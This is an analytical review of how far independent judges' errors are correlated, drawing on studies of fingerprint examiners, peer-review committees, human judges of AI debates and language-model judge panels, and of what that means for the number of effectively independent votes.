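Suppose 80 per cent of readers call each study in one half of a collection flawed, and 20 per cent call each study in the other half flawed. If the first half really is flawed and the second half is sound, readers are right 80 per cent of the time and their errors are independent given the truth. If the first half instead consists of small studies, and size is unrelated to flaws, readers are right only half the time and their errors have a correlation of 0.36. The verdicts are identical in both cases, so no analysis of the verdicts alone can distinguish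 the two cases.

*Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) proves a general version of this for judges who give scores. Without an outside reference or further assumptions, the designer cannot use the scores or the disagreement between judges to identify an error that all the judges share.

Logic can sometimes reveal a shared error without anyone checking which claim is false. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give judges pairs of opposite claims, such as that 61 is below 72 and that it is above 72. A judge who accepts both must be wrong about one, so two judges who each accept both have made the same mistake. The rate at which this happens is therefore a lower limit on how often they accept the same false claim.

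The true rate may be much higher, because two judges who both accept the false claim and reject the true one contradict neither themselves nor each other. In one of Gorbett and colleagues' examples, two judges accept the same false claim in 10 pairs out of 100, and the check detects six of these. It would probably detect fewer with methodologists, who would notice that they had just accepted the opposite claim about study 12.

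### Fingerprint examiners seven months later

Forensic scientists have tested the same judges twice on questions with known answers. In *Repeatability and Reproducibility of Decisions by Latent Fingerprint Examiners*, Ulery, Hicklin and colleagues (2012) gave each of 72 examiners 25 pairs of prints that the examiner had compared about seven months earlier. The examiners did not know they had seen the pairs before. They repeated about 90 per cent of their decisions, and most of the changes were to or from "inconclusive".

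These examiners repeated their errors less often than their correct decisions, but more often than they would have if their answers had been independent. In the initial test, they wrongly ruled out 8.8 per cent of the matching pairs they compared. When they saw the same pairs again, they repeated 30 per cent of those mistakes. If their overall error rate stayed the same, this implies a correlation of about 0.23 between an examiner's answers on the same pair, so repeated answers from one examiner would be worth at most about four independent answers, however many times the question was asked. Some of that correlation may come from prints that are hard for everyone. Different examiners often wrongly ruled out the same pair, and these mistakes were spread over half of all the matching pairs.

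No two examiners made the same false match, and none of the four false matches that Ulery and colleagues retested recurred. A second examiner therefore seems a better safeguard against a false match than against a missed one. But four cases are too few to rule out a recurrence rate of up to about 50 per cent.

This experiment bears directly on fresh answers. It doesn't test independent evidence, because everyone who judged a pair saw the same two images.

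### Two committees for one paper

The machine learning conference NeurIPS has twice sent about a tenth of its submissions to two separate committees. *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (Cortes and Lawrence, 2021) reports that the 2014 committees disagreed about whether to accept 43 of 166 papers, or 26 per cent. *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023) reports that the 2021 committees disagreed on 203 of 882, or 23 per cent. Committees accepting papers at random at the same rate would have disagreed on 35 per cent. The 2021 figure counts as agreements 118 papers that were withdrawn after their authors saw the reviews, and without them it rises to 27 per cent. In both years, each committee rejected about half of the papers that the other accepted.

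Cortes and Lawrence also split the variance of about 6,000 review scores. In their model, 1.28 comes from the paper, 0.24 from how generous or strict the reviewer generally is, and 1.27 from the remainder, which is the reviewer's particular opinion of that paper. Two reviewers' scores for the same paper should therefore have a correlation of about 0.50 after correction for generosity.

They compare this with the correlation of 0.55 between the two committees' average scores and find the figures consistent. But each committee had at least three reviewers, and averaging their scores reduces the variance that the model does not assign to the paper. The same model predicts a correlation of about 0.75 between averages of three, well above the measured value. Reviewers on one committee may have come to share a view that the other committee did not hold. If so, about a quarter of the variance that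 the model assigns to the paper comes from the committee.

The 2021 results fit this explanation. The correlation between committees was 0.575 before the reviewers' discussions and 0.586 afterwards, so discussion barely increased agreement between the committees. For 24 papers, the two committees reached opposite decisions, each unanimously. A designer who counted three unanimous reviewers as three independent answers would have been misled about those papers.

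In a follow-up survey of committee chairs whose committees had disagreed, 48 per cent of responses described the paper as borderline. Other disagreements arose because one committee found an incorrect proof or a methodological flaw that the other had missed, which is the kind of error that matters in the caffeine review.

These experiments are relevant to asking new judges the same question, but they measure how often verdicts agree rather than how often they are wrong, because nobody knows which papers deserved acceptance. Cortes and Lawrence point out that committees could agree perfectly by counting references and still choose the wrong papers. The experiments also don't test independent evidence, since both committees read the same papers. In 2021, the evidence differed slightly for 50 papers whose authors replied only to the committee that had given them higher scores.

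### People who judge AI debates

Most experiments on debate measure whether it makes judges more accurate on average. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) is the largest recent study of this kind, with five experiments and 507 people in total. Two copies of an AI model argued for opposite statements about subjects such as supersonic aircraft and quantum computers. About half the participants began with a mistaken belief about the general topic.

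Participants' accuracy rose from 41.3 to 57.6 per cent after they read a debate. When a single AI adviser argued for an assigned answer instead, accuracy went from 51.3 to 48.8 per cent, a change that could easily be due to chance. Voting raised groups' accuracy from 43.1 to 62.5 per cent, and weighting votes by confidence raised it from 45.8 to 65.3 per cent. Discussing the question after a debate did not improve accuracy, which was 63.0 per cent before the discussion and 62.2 per cent afterwards.

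Carro and colleagues do not report how strongly the judges' errors were correlated, and the voting results are too imprecise to show it. Individual judges in the pooled data were right 61.3 per cent of the time after a debate. Three independent judges with that accuracy would reach a correct majority 67 per cent of the time, while three who always made the same mistakes would stay at 61.3 per cent. The majority votes were right 62.5 per cent of the time, which is compatible with both cases because the margin of error is about 11 points either way, assuming 72 groups of about three people, a number consistent with the reported percentages. Each participant also judged only one debate, so the data cannot separate a person's general tendency to err from a reaction to that debate.

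In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), Rahman, Issaka and colleagues recruited 68 judges, half with mainstream beliefs about COVID-19 and half with sceptical ones. The judges assessed 121 factual claims in 448 debates and 448 sessions with a single AI adviser who was equally likely to argue for the right or the wrong answer. Their accuracy rose from 63.2 to 70.1 per cent with debate and fell from 61.4 to 60.0 per cent with the single adviser. The advantage of debate was 15.2 points for mainstream judges and a statistically insignificant 4.7 points for sceptical judges.

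These are also averages, but the design could support a test of shared errors, because each judge saw several claims and there were more than seven sessions per claim. Before the debates, mainstream judges were right 64 per cent of the time and sceptical judges 62 per cent. A panel that mixed them would gain from their different beliefs only if the two groups were wrong about different claims, and these averages don't show whether they were.

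In both experiments, the AI systems argued for whichever side the researchers assigned. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026), in *Confirmation Bias*, studied a more ordinary situation, in which people check answers they believe are mostly right. They gave 106 people 48 questions about contract law, evidence law, surgery and Lojban, an invented language. Participants first estimated the probability of each of two possible answers, then saw an AI model's answer and researched the question online for about 20 minutes. They knew the model was usually correct, and its accuracy was 75 per cent.

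Half of the participants also received the model's suggestions for what to research. They were right 73 per cent of the time and the others 74 per cent, no better than someone who accepted every AI answer. Participants were more confident in the model's answers after the research than before, even when those answers were wrong. Several explained that they had found nothing to contradict the model. Experts thought only 39 per cent of the suggested questions about wrong answers were likely to lead a non-expert towards the right answer.

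Recchia and colleagues also report part of the variance breakdown. On a log-odds scale, the probability that people assigned to the correct answer had a standard deviation of 0.85 between questions and 0.29 between participants. The variance between questions was almost nine times as large, so people tended to do badly on the same questions. Calculating an effective number of judges would also require the residual variance. If everyone simply accepted the model's answers, the 106 people would count as one judge, because they would all repeat the model's mistakes. The experiment is relevant to errors that judges share when they have the same source of evidence, but it doesn't test fresh answers or independent evidence.

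### Language models in place of people

Developers often replace human judges with language models because models are cheap and fast. A model can answer the same question thousands of times with no memory of its earlier answers, but those answers may still cluster around the same mistake, which repeated sampling can leave uncorrected. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) reports on 265,000 answers to difficult science and mathematics questions, 50 for each case that a participant in the study ran. In one set of results on science questions, models gave highly consistent answers in 77 per cent of cases, and 48 per cent of those answers were wrong.

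Using several different models as judges provides less independent evidence than the same number of independent judges would. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested nine models from seven developers on 1,000 pairs of sentences. The models had to decide whether the second sentence followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.39, which made the nine equivalent to 2.2 independent judges. Their majority vote was right 72.0 per cent of the time, barely more than the best single model's 71.8 per cent. A majority vote of independent judges of the same quality would have been right about 94 per cent of the time. When all nine models agreed, they were still wrong 9.1 per cent of the time.

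Kohli checked whether the correlation arose only because some questions are harder than others. Shuffling each model's errors among questions of similar difficulty reduced the correlation to 0.06, so difficulty explains little of it. Rewording the instructions made almost no difference, but asking the models to reason step by step increased the correlation to 0.46.

Human panels did better in Kohli's estimate. Ten people were worth between 4.0 and 5.8 independent judges across three sets of questions, which by the same formula means correlations between 0.16 and 0.08. The estimate probably overstates how independent people are, because Kohli counts the majority answer of 100 human annotators as correct. A mistake that most of them share is therefore not counted as an error.

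Choosing models from different developers reduces the correlation, but not necessarily the number of shared mistakes. If two judges accept false claims with probabilities *p*₁ and *p*₂, and their errors have correlation *r*, Gorbett and colleagues write the probability that both accept a false claim as

*p*₁*p*₂ + *r*√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)*p*₂(1 − *p*₂))

Suppose two models each accept 20 per cent of false claims and *r* is 0.36. They then both accept the same false claim 9.8 per cent of the time. Replacing one with a model from another family might lower *r* to 0.26, which would reduce the figure to 8.2 per cent. But if the new model accepts 25 per cent of false claims, the figure falls only to 9.5 per cent.

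Gorbett and colleagues found a similar pattern in 15 models from five families when they read each model's judgement from its internal activity. With one method, pairing models from different families reduced the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but shared mistakes fell only from 9.8 to 8.9 per cent. With another method, the correlation fell from 0.42 to 0.35, while shared mistakes rose from 8.4 to 8.9 per cent.

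Better models may share more errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compared hundreds of models and found that when two models were both wrong, they were more likely to agree if they were more accurate overall. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a multiple-choice question wrong picked the same wrong option 87 per cent of the time on average. A majority of 15 models was right on 84.3 per cent of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5 per cent and at least one of the 15 was right on 98.4 per cent.

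Correlations between pairs of judges can also understate how often all the judges are wrong together. In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, Chen (2026) tested 67 models and found that all of them were wrong on the same 5.2 per cent of open-ended mathematics questions. A statistical model fitted to the correlations between pairs predicted only 2.3 per cent. No vote or other way of choosing among the models' answers can be right on those questions. A designer should therefore measure how often every judge is wrong on the same question, as well as the correlation between pairs.

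These measurements bear on whether judges' errors are independent given the truth, but they don't test independent evidence, because all the models in a panel answered the same questions from the same text.

Studies of debate with model judges, like those with human judges, report average accuracy. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, had a strong model propose solutions to programming and logic problems, with or without a critic, and asked a weaker model whether each solution was correct. The critic helped in three of five pairings of strong and weak models. With the main set of instructions, the judge's score, which gives equal weight to recognising correct and incorrect solutions, rose by 14 to 16 points in those three pairings. There, the critic was better than the judge at recognising correct solutions, and the judge checked the critic's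 claims instead of just summarising them. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge checked much less after a critique. One critique gave most of the benefit, and further rounds of argument added nothing measurable.

Carro and colleagues also tested panels of three and seven models. The larger panels were not significantly more accurate under any voting or discussion rule. In panels of copies of one model, members abandoned right answers under pressure from a majority more often than they corrected wrong ones. In panels of seven that combined different models and simulated backgrounds, however, discussion raised accuracy from 58.3 to 64.3 per cent. Carro and colleagues varied the models and backgrounds together, so it is unclear whether one or both accounted for the improvement.
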